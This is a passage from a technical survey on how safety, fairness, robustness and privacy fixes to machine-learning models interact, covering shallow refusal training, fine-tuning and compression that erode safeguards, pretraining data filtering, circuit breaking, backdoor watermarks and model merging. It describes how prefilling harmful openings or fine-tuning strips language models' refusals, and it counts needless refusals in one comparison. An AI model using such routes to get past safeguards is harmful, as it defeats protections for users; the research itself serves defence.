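Suppose the base model gives the opening a probability of 0.8 and the continuation 0.9, for a combined probability of 0.72. Shallow safety training cuts the opening to 0.01 and leaves the continuation unchanged, so the combined probability falls to 0.009. If later fine-tuning happens to raise the opening to 0.5, the combined probability rises to 0.45. If the safety training had also cut the continuation to 0.05, the combined probability after fine-tuning would be 0.025.

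Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between safety-trained and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. They attribute this to the usual training methods. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what it would have written next.

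This may also be why harmless fine-tuning does so much damage. In the linear model of pretraining, fine-tuning did not change features that were absent from the new data. But every training answer has an opening, so every example can change how the model begins its answers, and refusals depend on those first few tokens.

### Two repairs

One repair uses augmentation to deepen the safety training. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples of refusals to harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came immediately, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and the model's original answers to preserve its normal behaviour.

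When the researchers supplied the first 10 tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama model produced harmful text 51.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the retrained model. The retrained model's answers were almost as good as the original's, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model's answers, down from 51.8%. The retrained model also kept more of its safety after further fine-tuning on harmless data, though fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still undo that safety.

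The other repair is a form of regularisation that constrains the later fine-tuning instead. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answers. The repair multiplies the training signal from token t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log π₀(y_t) − log π(y_t)])

Here π₀(y_t) is the probability that the safety-trained model gave the token, π(y_t) is its current probability, and σ is the same function as in DPO. When fine-tuning starts, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. The weight shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was, and a larger β_t makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 with a β_t of 2 and 0.89 with a β_t of 0.1. The opening of the answer therefore stays close to the safety-trained model's,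 while the rest can change almost freely.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless datasets with and without the constraint. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
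| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematical word problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint prevents most of the loss of safety and lowers performance only slightly on two of the tasks. On mathematics, it lowers performance by 4.3 points to prevent a small loss of safety. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, so there was almost no loss to prevent.

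Newer work suggests the order of examples within a single fix also affects its depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

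A model with shallow training can still recognise harmful text later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the text gets longer. But the signal is strong only at markers that normally open the assistant's turn, which the method inserts partway through the answer. The weakness may therefore be that the model doesn't act on what it recognises.

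### Order sensitivity in 417 combinations

Refusals are only one example of an earlier fix that a later change can damage. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of changes to a trained model, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The changes were of three kinds:

- Fact editing changes a model's answers to particular questions, for instance because a fact is out of date.
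- Unlearning removes unwanted knowledge, in this case hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation).

They applied each pair in both orders and defined

order sensitivity = |score after A then B − score after B then A|

Suppose 60% of edits still work when a developer edits a model and then compresses it, and 90% work when the developer compresses it first. Order sensitivity is the difference between the two, 30 points. Order-free error is how far the better order falls short of a perfect score, 10 points here. The paper's printed formula for order-free error uses the worse order, but the paper's description and results fit only the better one. For example, one pair of methods has an order sensitivity of 0.36 and an order-free error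 of 0.21, which implies a score of 0.79. If 0.79 were the worse order's score, the better order would score 1.15, above the maximum of 1.

With that settled, the two measures give the score for each order. These are scores for whether the edits worked, with 4-bit quantisation or with 25% of the weights pruned:

| Editing method | Combined with | Better order | Worse order | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
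| Fine-tuning | GPTQ (quantisation) | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ (quantisation) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | Wanda (pruning) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| MEMIT | SparseGPT (pruning) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU (unlearning) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

MEMIT calculates changes to selected weights directly instead of training the whole model. Gradient difference makes unwanted text less likely while keeping the model's predictions on other text steady. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted topic.

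The method matters at least as much as the kind of change. GPTQ and AWQ both quantize the model to the same number of bits, but the order makes nine times as much difference with GPTQ as with AWQ. With gradient difference, the wrong order loses two-thirds of the benefit of editing, while either order works with RMU.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that editing generally works better after compression, except with GPTQ, and that unlearning generally works better before compression. A developer who needs all three would therefore do best to unlearn, then compress, then edit. Most compressed models have to be decompressed for editing, so the researchers compressed them again afterwards with the same method. The finding about unlearning held up fairly well on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, but the results for editing with compression varied between models.

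A general-knowledge test such as MMLU would not have detected most of these effects. With MEMIT and Wanda, the order made no difference to the MMLU score but changed the editing score by 0.24. The editing score can also mislead. LoRA edits combined with gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method, had an editing score of 1.00 in one order and 0 in the other, but the successful edits were in a model that had lost most of its other knowledge. Even in the better order for MMLU, the pair scored only 36% on that test, and guessing gets 25%.

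### Which tuning method does least damage

Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't test refusals or fairness. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues measured both after parameter-efficient tuning on harmless conversations in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025). They tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 8 billion weights, and analysed 235 models after discarding 29 that had broken down or could barely hold a conversation.

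They compared LoRA with IA³, which trains multipliers for some of the model's internal signals, and with two methods that train prompts, prompt tuning and P-tuning.

Trained prompts did the most damage to earlier fixes, even though they leave every original weight unchanged. P-tuning reduced the average share of safe answers in all 11 categories of harmful request and prompt tuning reduced it in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each increased it in six. P-tuning was also the least predictable, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points in its effect on safety, compared with 3.1 for IA³. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that trained prompts change the input so directly that they can bypass a model's safeguards.

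The starting model mattered about as much as the method. Gemma was the only one whose safety fell significantly on average. Llama was stable and Qwen improved slightly. Mistral, whose makers describe no safety training, answered only 55% of harmful requests safely before tuning, and its results varied the most. Across all the tuned models, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant, but some models became much safer and others much less safe.

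Fairness followed a different pattern. Some fairness questions can't be answered from the text, such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths, so the correct answer is "unknown". A quarter of the tuned models lost at least 13 points of accuracy on such questions. Llama's refusals had been stable, but a quarter of its versions lost at least 30 points here. IA³ caused no significant decline on any fairness measure.

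Changes in safety had no clear correlation with changes in stereotyping on these ambiguous questions. In Gemma, bias tended to rise as the model became safer and more useful. A developer who retests only refusals after fine-tuning could therefore miss a large loss of fairness.

The data's subject seems to matter less. When Taraghi and colleagues tuned 96 more models on programming tasks, safety again fell, by about as much as in comparable models tuned on conversations. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, saw a far larger change after fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 on mathematics. Given prompts designed to suppress its moral judgement, the model called 91.8% of immoral actions "not wrong", up from 10.2% before fine-tuning. But this measure counts only immoral actions, so a model that had stopped judging and always answered "not wrong" would score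 100%.

### Compression as a later step

Asante and colleagues were mainly interested in low-rank compression, which replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. They compressed the 13-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 to half its size with three methods.

| Property | Effect of compression |
|---|---|
| Repeating private details from the training data | Less often with every method |
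| Revealing personal details from the conversation | More often, unless the prompt contained examples of revealing them |
| Judging whether actions are wrong | Worse, by up to 40% when the prompt had no examples |
| Equal treatment in predicting incomes | Worse with two methods, nearly unchanged with BASEL |
| Resistance to adversarial text | Mixed, but often better |

Some of the improvements may be side effects of compression weakening the model. A model that has lost some of what it memorised has fewer private details to repeat. Resistance to adversarial text is measured by the drop in accuracy from ordinary to altered text, and this drop can shrink just because the compressed model does worse on ordinary text.

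Asante and colleagues attribute the increase in leaks from conversations to compression disrupting the model's safety mechanisms. That fits poorly with the fact that they used a base model, which had no safety training. A simpler explanation is that compression damages the model's ability to follow instructions, which is how they explain why compressed models leaked slightly less when the prompt demonstrated leaking.

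Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, compressed Llama-2-Chat, a safety-trained model with 13 billion weights. Storing the weights with 8 bits largely preserved adversarial robustness, fairness, moral judgement and robustness to unfamiliar inputs. At 4 and 3 bits, the model compressed with GPTQ lost more than 10% on adversarial text and also did much worse on moral judgements and unfamiliar inputs, while the model compressed with AWQ mostly kept its performance. At 4 bits, MMLU accuracy hardly changed with either method.

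Lu and colleagues used a different model and different earlier training from Kolbeinsson and colleagues, but their results agree. AWQ doesn't preserve every property, however, since its fairness score fell at 3 bits while GPTQ's stayed high. A developer who has made a model fair or robust has to test it again after compression, because people will use the compressed version.

### When to add safety data

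If later changes can undo a fix, a developer could try putting it into pretraining, before everything else. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how early is best. They pretrained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. Every model started on text with harmful content removed. The researchers added safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, except for one model that never received any.

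The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, as well as conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs the researchers also inserted a marker into harmful text. The model learned to predict this marker, and a method called SafeBeam uses those predictions to produce safer answers. It generates several candidate answers at once and repeatedly drops those in which the model predicts the marker is most likely to come next.

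The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training as an assistant | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further harmless training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack from optimised text added to the request | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

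The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, the test that matters most for a fix other people will build on. Early safety data did not make the models less capable. Models that received it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for those that never did.

Sam and colleagues suspect that a model needs some general knowledge of language before safety data can teach it more than superficial rules, but that SafeBeam benefits from as much practice with the marker as possible. They haven't tested either explanation. Starting earlier also means training on more safety data. The model sees up to 600 billion tokens of the mixture containing that data if it starts at 0%, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of timing, although quantity alone can't explain why the middle values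 often did best. The models are also very small by current standards.

### Filtering the pretraining data

With ordinary generation, the model that saw only harmless text throughout pretraining was the least safe immediately afterward. This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got strong protection by removing text from the pretraining data. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge of hazardous biology, and they tested for that knowledge with harmless questions on related topics.

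Their filter flags every document containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removes all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version uses a small classifier in the final stage of training to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data, and found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. On the questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

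The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains LoRA updates that preserve the model's activations for harmless text and turn those for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. The two approaches gave similar protection before any further training. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase. The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to restore that knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

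The likely reason is that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so a small change can bring it back. A filtered model has to learn the missing knowledge from new data, and ordinary articles don't contain much of it.

Filtering and circuit breaking also cover different weaknesses. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt, and circuit breaking largely prevented this. Models with both safeguards resisted direct interference with their activations and prompts containing worked examples better than models with only one, and did about as well on the other tests. But none of the models withstood further fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. Fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplies the information that was filtered out.

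In another addition that failed, O'Brien and colleagues mixed synthetic documents containing false information about the filtered topics into the last stage of a filtered model's pretraining, expecting this to protect it further. The documents often raised the model's score on the hazardous-knowledge questions instead. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the model guess the answers from their wording.

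O'Brien and colleagues also try to explain why findings on harmless pretraining data appear to conflict. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found that their models sometimes resisted manipulation less well after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents. A model doesn't need such knowledge to be toxic or willing to comply with a harmful request, and it may have to understand harmful behaviour to refuse it. The results of Sam and colleagues fit this hypothesis, since they tested whether models complied with harmful requests. But no one has yet filtered both kinds of text from the same model's pretraining data and compared the effects.

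## Predicting which fixes conflict, and ways to combine them

A developer with ten candidate fixes has 45 pairs to test, or 90 if the order matters. A rule that predicted the conflicts would save most of that work. Robustness and fairness are a good pair to start with, because many developers need both and the usual way of making a model robust can make it less fair.

### How adversarial training widens gaps between classes

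In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images split equally among ten classes. In their tests, an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
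| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every picture in these four classes. Adversarial training gave all four some protection, but it protected cars almost four times as much as cats. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for cars.

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with two classes that differ in spread. Suppose a model classifies examples using a single measurement. The measurement averages −2 in an easy class, with a standard deviation of 1, and +2 in a hard class, with a standard deviation of 2. The model assigns everything above some threshold to the hard class, and an attacker can shift any measurement by 1.

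| Training | Threshold | Easy class, error | Hard class, error | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training minimises errors after the attacker has pushed the classes towards each other, so in effect it works with averages of −1 and +1 and more overlap between the classes. Moving the threshold into the hard class adds relatively few errors there, because its examples are spread out, and removes many from the tightly packed easy class. This lowers average error under attack only from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it opens a gap of 24 points between two classes that had been about equally vulnerable.

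Xu and colleagues prove that, for data of this kind, adversarial training always raises ordinary error on the hard class and lowers it on the easy class. On CIFAR-10, ordinary error rose even on easy classes such as cars and ships, so the theorem explains the widening gap between classes but not the general loss of accuracy.

Their repair keeps adversarial training and adds two adjustments. Reweighting gives more weight to classes with unusually high error, and remargining trains the model against larger alterations to pictures in those classes. They added remargining because reweighting did little to reduce errors on pictures that the model gets right until someone alters them. Giving these errors more weight for pictures of deer made them less common but increased errors on unaltered pictures of deer.

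| Method | Worst class, ordinary error | Worst class, error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 33.8% | 82.7% |
| With reweighting | 22.5% | 73.3% |
| With remargining | 24.9% | 75.5% |
| With both | 26.8% | 69.5% |

(The paper gives the worst ordinary error as both 33.8% and 34.8%, the figure shown above for cats.) Under attack, the adjustments gain 9.4 and 7.2 points separately and 13.2 together, an interaction of −3.4. On ordinary pictures they conflict, because together they gain 7.0 points, less than either gains alone. With both adjustments, average ordinary error rises only slightly, from 15.5% to 17.0%, and average error under attack falls from 56.4% to 52.7%. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several successors, including one that adapts the strength of the training attack to each class and one that optimises the worst class directly.

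### Robustness and fairness between groups of people

Cats and cars aren't social groups, and results for classes may not carry over to people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their fairness measure was the parity gap, the share of men whom the model labels high earners minus the share of women. They put both aims into one training problem:

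minimise over θ: adversarial loss, subject to (average probability for men − average probability for women)² ≤ τ

The budget τ limits the gap in average predicted probability to √τ, or about 12 percentage points when τ is 0.015. A penalty grows during training for as long as the model exceeds the budget. These are the results for a small neural network, with gaps in percentage points:

| Training | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, ordinary data | Parity gap, attacked | Recognition gap, attacked |
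|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | +6.4 |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| Adversarial, with budget | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −9.8 |

Balanced accuracy here is the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else. Adversarial training hardly changed the parity gap on ordinary data, but it stopped the attack from widening the gap. Adding the budget then halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

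The last column compares the shares of actual high earners that the model recognises, again as men minus women. The budget reversed this gap, so a model that had favoured high-earning men came to favour high-earning women by about as much. The two measures diverge when the groups have different shares of high earners. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners. A perfect model has no recognition gap but a parity gap of 20 points. A model that must label 20 people in each group as high earners misses at least 10 of the 30 men but can still recognise all 10 women. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, points out that several common definitions of group fairness provably can't all hold at once, so someone has to choose among them before asking whether fairness and robustness add up.

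Rivas and Frank didn't train a model with the budget alone, so their results can't be used to estimate an interaction. Their models are also very small, and the attacker could alter only six numerical fields.

Fairness fixes can also weaken robustness. Cresswell cites work showing that they can move a model's decision boundary closer to its training examples, which makes those examples easier to attack. In the threshold example, moving the threshold back to −0.34 to help the hard class raises the easy class's error under attack from 10.8% to 25.5%. The census models showed no such damage, as the attack overturned 3.3% of correct predictions without the budget and 3.0% with it.

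### What tests on pretrained models cover

There is much less evidence on this pair for pretrained models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that adversarial training can worsen fairness in them but reports no measurement. Its example, hate-speech detectors that wrongly flag African American English, shows bias but doesn't involve adversarial training. The scores given earlier for adversarially trained CLIP models are averages over whole datasets, so a class that did as badly as cats wouldn't show up. But those models lost accuracy very unevenly across tasks. Cresswell also lists biased representations learned in pretraining as a suspected cause of unequal robustness, which is a reason to expect the problem in adapted models too.

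*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares the worst-group accuracy of CLIP models after group DRO and after weight averaging, a fix for distribution shift that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned classifiers. With a large CLIP model on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.8% and weight averaging only 65.9%, although weight averaging had slightly higher average accuracy. With a smaller CLIP model on CelebA, weight averaging did slightly better, at 85.6% against 84.1%. A fix for distribution shift therefore can't be relied on to help the worst group. The comparison didn't combine the two methods or include adversarial training.

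Noise also makes conflicts hard to identify, because an interaction between two fixes would be harder to detect than the effect of one. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-examined a medical method unrelated to the 2022 debiasing paper of the same name. It found weak evidence that fine-tuning CLIP made it fairer across patient groups, partly because the results had high standard deviations.

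### Privacy, fairness and a suspected common cause

Some conflicts are mathematically certain under stated conditions. Differential privacy adds noise to training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for any set S of possible models

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

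*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites proofs that no accurate yes-or-no classifier can meet the strictest definitions of both privacy and fairness. These are differential privacy with δ = 0 and exact fairness guaranteed on whatever data the developer uses.

If δ is 0 and fairness must be exact, a model has to give everybody the same answer, which makes it useless. Training that can produce a model from one dataset can then also produce it from any dataset that differs in one record. Changing one record at a time leads to every dataset of the same size, so the model would have to be exactly fair on all of them. For any two people in different groups, one of those datasets makes them the only qualified members of their groups, and exact fairness then requires the same answer for both. The argument doesn't hold if fairness can be approximate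 or can fail occasionally, and researchers have built several training methods designed for both privacy and fairness.

In practice, the conflict comes largely from how private training handles unusual examples. The standard method clips each example's gradient, which determines how the example changes the model's weights, to a maximum length and then adds noise. Suppose an example from a common group has a gradient of length 0.5 and one from a rare, badly served group has a gradient of length 4. With a limit of 1, the rare example's influence falls from eight times the common example's to twice. Cresswell identifies this uneven clipping as the main reason that private training widens accuracy gaps. Group DRO does roughly the opposite, increasing the influence of the groups the model serves worst.

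In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed many such side effects and conjectured that overfitting and memorisation underlie them. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation is measured for a single record. If a model gives the correct label for a record with probability 0.95 when that record was in the training data and 0.30 when it wasn't, the memorisation score is 0.65.

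The conjecture fits the conflict over privacy, because private training limits memorisation, which models rely on most for rare examples. It also fits a side effect of adversarial training, which can give single records more influence over the model. Cresswell cites a study in which all six defences tested against adversarial examples made it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The survey's framework predicted two interactions that nobody had studied, and experiments confirmed both. The framework helps a developer decide which risks to recheck after applying one fix, but it doesn't directly settle whether two fixes can work together.

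### The DEF\CON procedure

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan designed DEF\CON to answer that question without any training runs. It sorts fixes into three stages: preparing the data, training the model, and changing the finished model or its outputs. Their paper calls the data stage "pre-training", which has nothing to do with the pretraining of a model like CLIP. For a pair of fixes applied in a given order, the steps are:

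1. Do both fixes act at the same stage? If so, go to step 2. If not, go to step 3.
2. Does the later fix make a global change, meaning one that alters the whole model or every training record? If so, predict a conflict, because it will override the earlier fix. If it alters only particular records or predictions, or nothing at all, predict that the two are compatible.
3. Does the earlier fix rely on a weakness in the model? If not, predict that the two are compatible.
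4. Does the later fix remove that weakness? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that the two are compatible.

Watermarks are the main example of a fix that relies on a weakness. To prove later that a model is theirs, developers can add a white patch to a tenth of the training pictures and teach the model to give those pictures a chosen label. This hidden response is a backdoor, the same kind that an attacker can plant by tampering with training data. In a classifier for pictures of clothing, the watermark worked on 99.9% of marked pictures. After Duddu and colleagues added fine-tuning to remove backdoors, the watermark worked on only 10.2%, about the same as in a model that never had one.

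DEF\CON predicted which fixes conflict more accurately than a simpler rule, which counts two fixes as compatible only if they act at different stages. Both were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of compatible pairs and the percentage of conflicting pairs identified correctly. On eight pairs from earlier studies, DEF\CON scored 90% and the simple rule 40%. On 30 new pairs, they scored 86% and 36%. Calling every pair compatible would score 50%, which is higher than the simple rule scored on either set.

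The 90% is weak evidence, because the researchers used earlier studies to refine the procedure. On the new pairs, DEF\CON scored 81% at first. It reached 86% after the researchers tuned the settings of the conflicting pairs and one conflict that it had missed disappeared. That left only seven real conflicts, and DEF\CON had predicted five of them. All five involved a watermark made from a backdoor, followed by a fix that removes backdoors.

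Of the two remaining misses, adversarial training followed by pruning matters more for robustness. It reduced accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces. DEF\CON doesn't flag this pair because the fixes act at different stages, so it doesn't check whether pruning is a global change. Applying that check to every pair would have caught the conflict, but it would also have rejected four pairs that worked.

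All these tests used small image classifiers. One was a two-layer network that classified 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. The other was VGG16, an older design, which judged from small photographs whether a person was under 30. The researchers also left out all ten pairs in which both fixes act during training. DEF\CON predicts a conflict for all ten, but these predictions remain untested, including the one for this report's central pair, adversarial training with a fairness penalty.

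### The procedure applied to one pretrained model

A developer might paste random backgrounds into a CLIP model's fine-tuning images, fine-tune the model against adversarial examples, and then fine-tune it again with a penalty that hides people's gender.

| Earlier fix, then later fix | Same stage? | Deciding question | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, then adversarial fine-tuning | No | Does augmentation rely on a weakness? No | Compatible |
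| Augmentation, then fairness fine-tuning | No | Does augmentation rely on a weakness? No | Compatible |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, then fairness fine-tuning | Yes, training | Is the later change global? Yes | **Conflict** |

Swapping the two rounds of fine-tuning doesn't help, since adversarial fine-tuning is a global change too.

The prediction that augmentation is safe assumes the developer prepares the data once. But a pretrained model often goes through several rounds of fine-tuning, each with its own data. If the fairness round uses the original pictures, the backgrounds predict the labels again and the model can relearn the false cue. The developer should therefore use the augmented pictures in both rounds.

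The prediction of conflict may be too pessimistic. DEF\CON treats every global change as overriding earlier ones, but fine-tuning can change a model a lot or hardly at all. The advantage from Anthropic's training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and one unlearning method worked about equally well whether it was applied before or after fact editing. A predicted conflict is best treated as a reason to test that pair of fixes first, or to avoid applying them in sequence.

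### One loss, mixed data or merged weights

A developer can pursue both aims in one training run by using a joint loss, as Rivas and Frank did, and see how much improving one worsens the other. When they tightened the budget τ from 0.025 to 0.005, the small neural network's parity gap under attack fell from 14.8 to 2.9 points and its balanced accuracy fell from 73.1% to about 67%. Results from GRACE, which combines ordinary and worst-case losses, suggest that a joint loss can also work on CLIP. Duddu and colleagues object that such methods require changes to the fixes, suit only the pair they were designed for, and have been hard to extend beyond two defences.

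Mixing data is simpler. The developer trains one model on examples for every aim and adjusts the proportions. Merging instead trains a separate model for each aim, all from the same starting weights θ₀, and then combines what they learned:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θᵢ denotes the weights of the model trained for aim i, and wᵢ sets how much that model counts. When the wᵢ sum to 1, this is weight averaging. A developer can change the wᵢ later without retraining. But averaging can cancel out what training changed. If training for honesty changes two weights by (+2, +1) and training for harmlessness changes them by (−2, +1), averaging the models with equal wᵢ gives a change of (0, +1), so the changes to the first weight cancel out.

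Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared mixing data with merging models on two assistants, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used DPO with ten preference datasets and measured helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The aims conflicted. Training Llama for honesty raised its honesty score by 2.2% but lowered its harmlessness score by 3.4%. Training Mistral for harmlessness raised its harmlessness score by 1.5% but lowered its honesty score by 5.1%.

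They tried three ways of choosing the data mix and 12 existing ways of merging, then added a merging method of their own, RESM. These are the main results for Llama, where higher is better throughout:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Avoids needless refusals | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mix | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
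| Plain weight average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| Best existing merge (TSVM) | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

TSVM breaks each model's changes to a layer into a few main directions, then adjusts those directions so the models interfere less with each other. RESM also gives more weight to unusually large changes and varies the number of directions kept in each layer. Every gain was much smaller on Mistral, at 1.5% for the best data mix, 2.5% for TSVM, 3.4% for RESM and almost nothing for the plain average.

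On each assistant Yang and colleagues tested, only three of the 12 existing merging methods beat the best data mix, and only TSVM did so on both. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that merging is superior to mixing. Merging also had more chances to produce a high score, because they compared 12 existing methods with only three mixes.

RESM's average score on Llama rose even though its safety score fell by 1.2 points. The average gives helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness equal weight, and harmlessness combines the safety and needless-refusal scores. About three-quarters of the gain came from harmlessness, and all of that came from fewer needless refusals. The best data mix raised safety by 0.9 points, so a developer worried mainly about harmful answers might reasonably choose the mix.

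All the merged models had gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't show whether merging an adversarially trained model with a debiased one would keep both benefits. Because each model would be trained without the other's objective, the merged weights could miss a compromise that training with a joint loss would find.

### Can causal knowledge remove the conflicts?

In May 2026, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *Position*. They argue that each kind of trustworthiness requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when something changes. For fairness, the change is in a person's group, for robustness it is in the surroundings, and for privacy it is in whether one person's record was in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary data works against this requirement, because a model can improve its accuracy by using any cue that predicts the answer.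 Conflicts arise when a fix suppresses useful information along with harmful information, and Binkyte and colleagues argue that knowing what causes what lets a developer separate the two.

They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and a model that predicts which of them will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects laboratory results, which are a legitimate clinical reason for a prediction. It also affects a patient's type of insurance, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. The hospital affects readmission through its policies, and it also leaves marks in the medical images that are unrelated to the patient's health.

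A standard fairness penalty made the model rely less on age-related information in general, including the laboratory results, so accuracy fell. Adding noise to every input for privacy also lowered accuracy, and an attacker could still infer the type of insurance from other information. The causal model used only the laboratory results and the hospital. It scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and second best on robustness at an unfamiliar hospital.

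The test's design accounts for some of that success. Binkyte and colleagues gave the causal model the true diagram of causes and defined explainability as reliance on the same inputs that the causal model used. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so removing it improved both. Insurance does affect readmission in the simulation, so removing it should also have reduced accuracy somewhat. But only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly, which may have offset the loss. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, and that they tested only one simulated world.

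Causal knowledge also can't resolve every conflict. In the threshold example, the model's only measurement does indicate the class, so there is no false cue to remove, and adversarial training still shifts errors onto the hard class. A causal diagram can't settle whether a decision may acceptably rest on a real effect of age, because that is a question of values.

The most practical objection is that developers seldom have such a diagram. Experts can disagree about what it should look like, and methods that infer it from data need strong assumptions. A wrong diagram can lead a developer to remove a genuine cause and keep a false one. Getting the diagram right is even harder for pretrained models, because their inputs are pixels or words instead of a short list of variables, and their internal numbers often mix several concepts.

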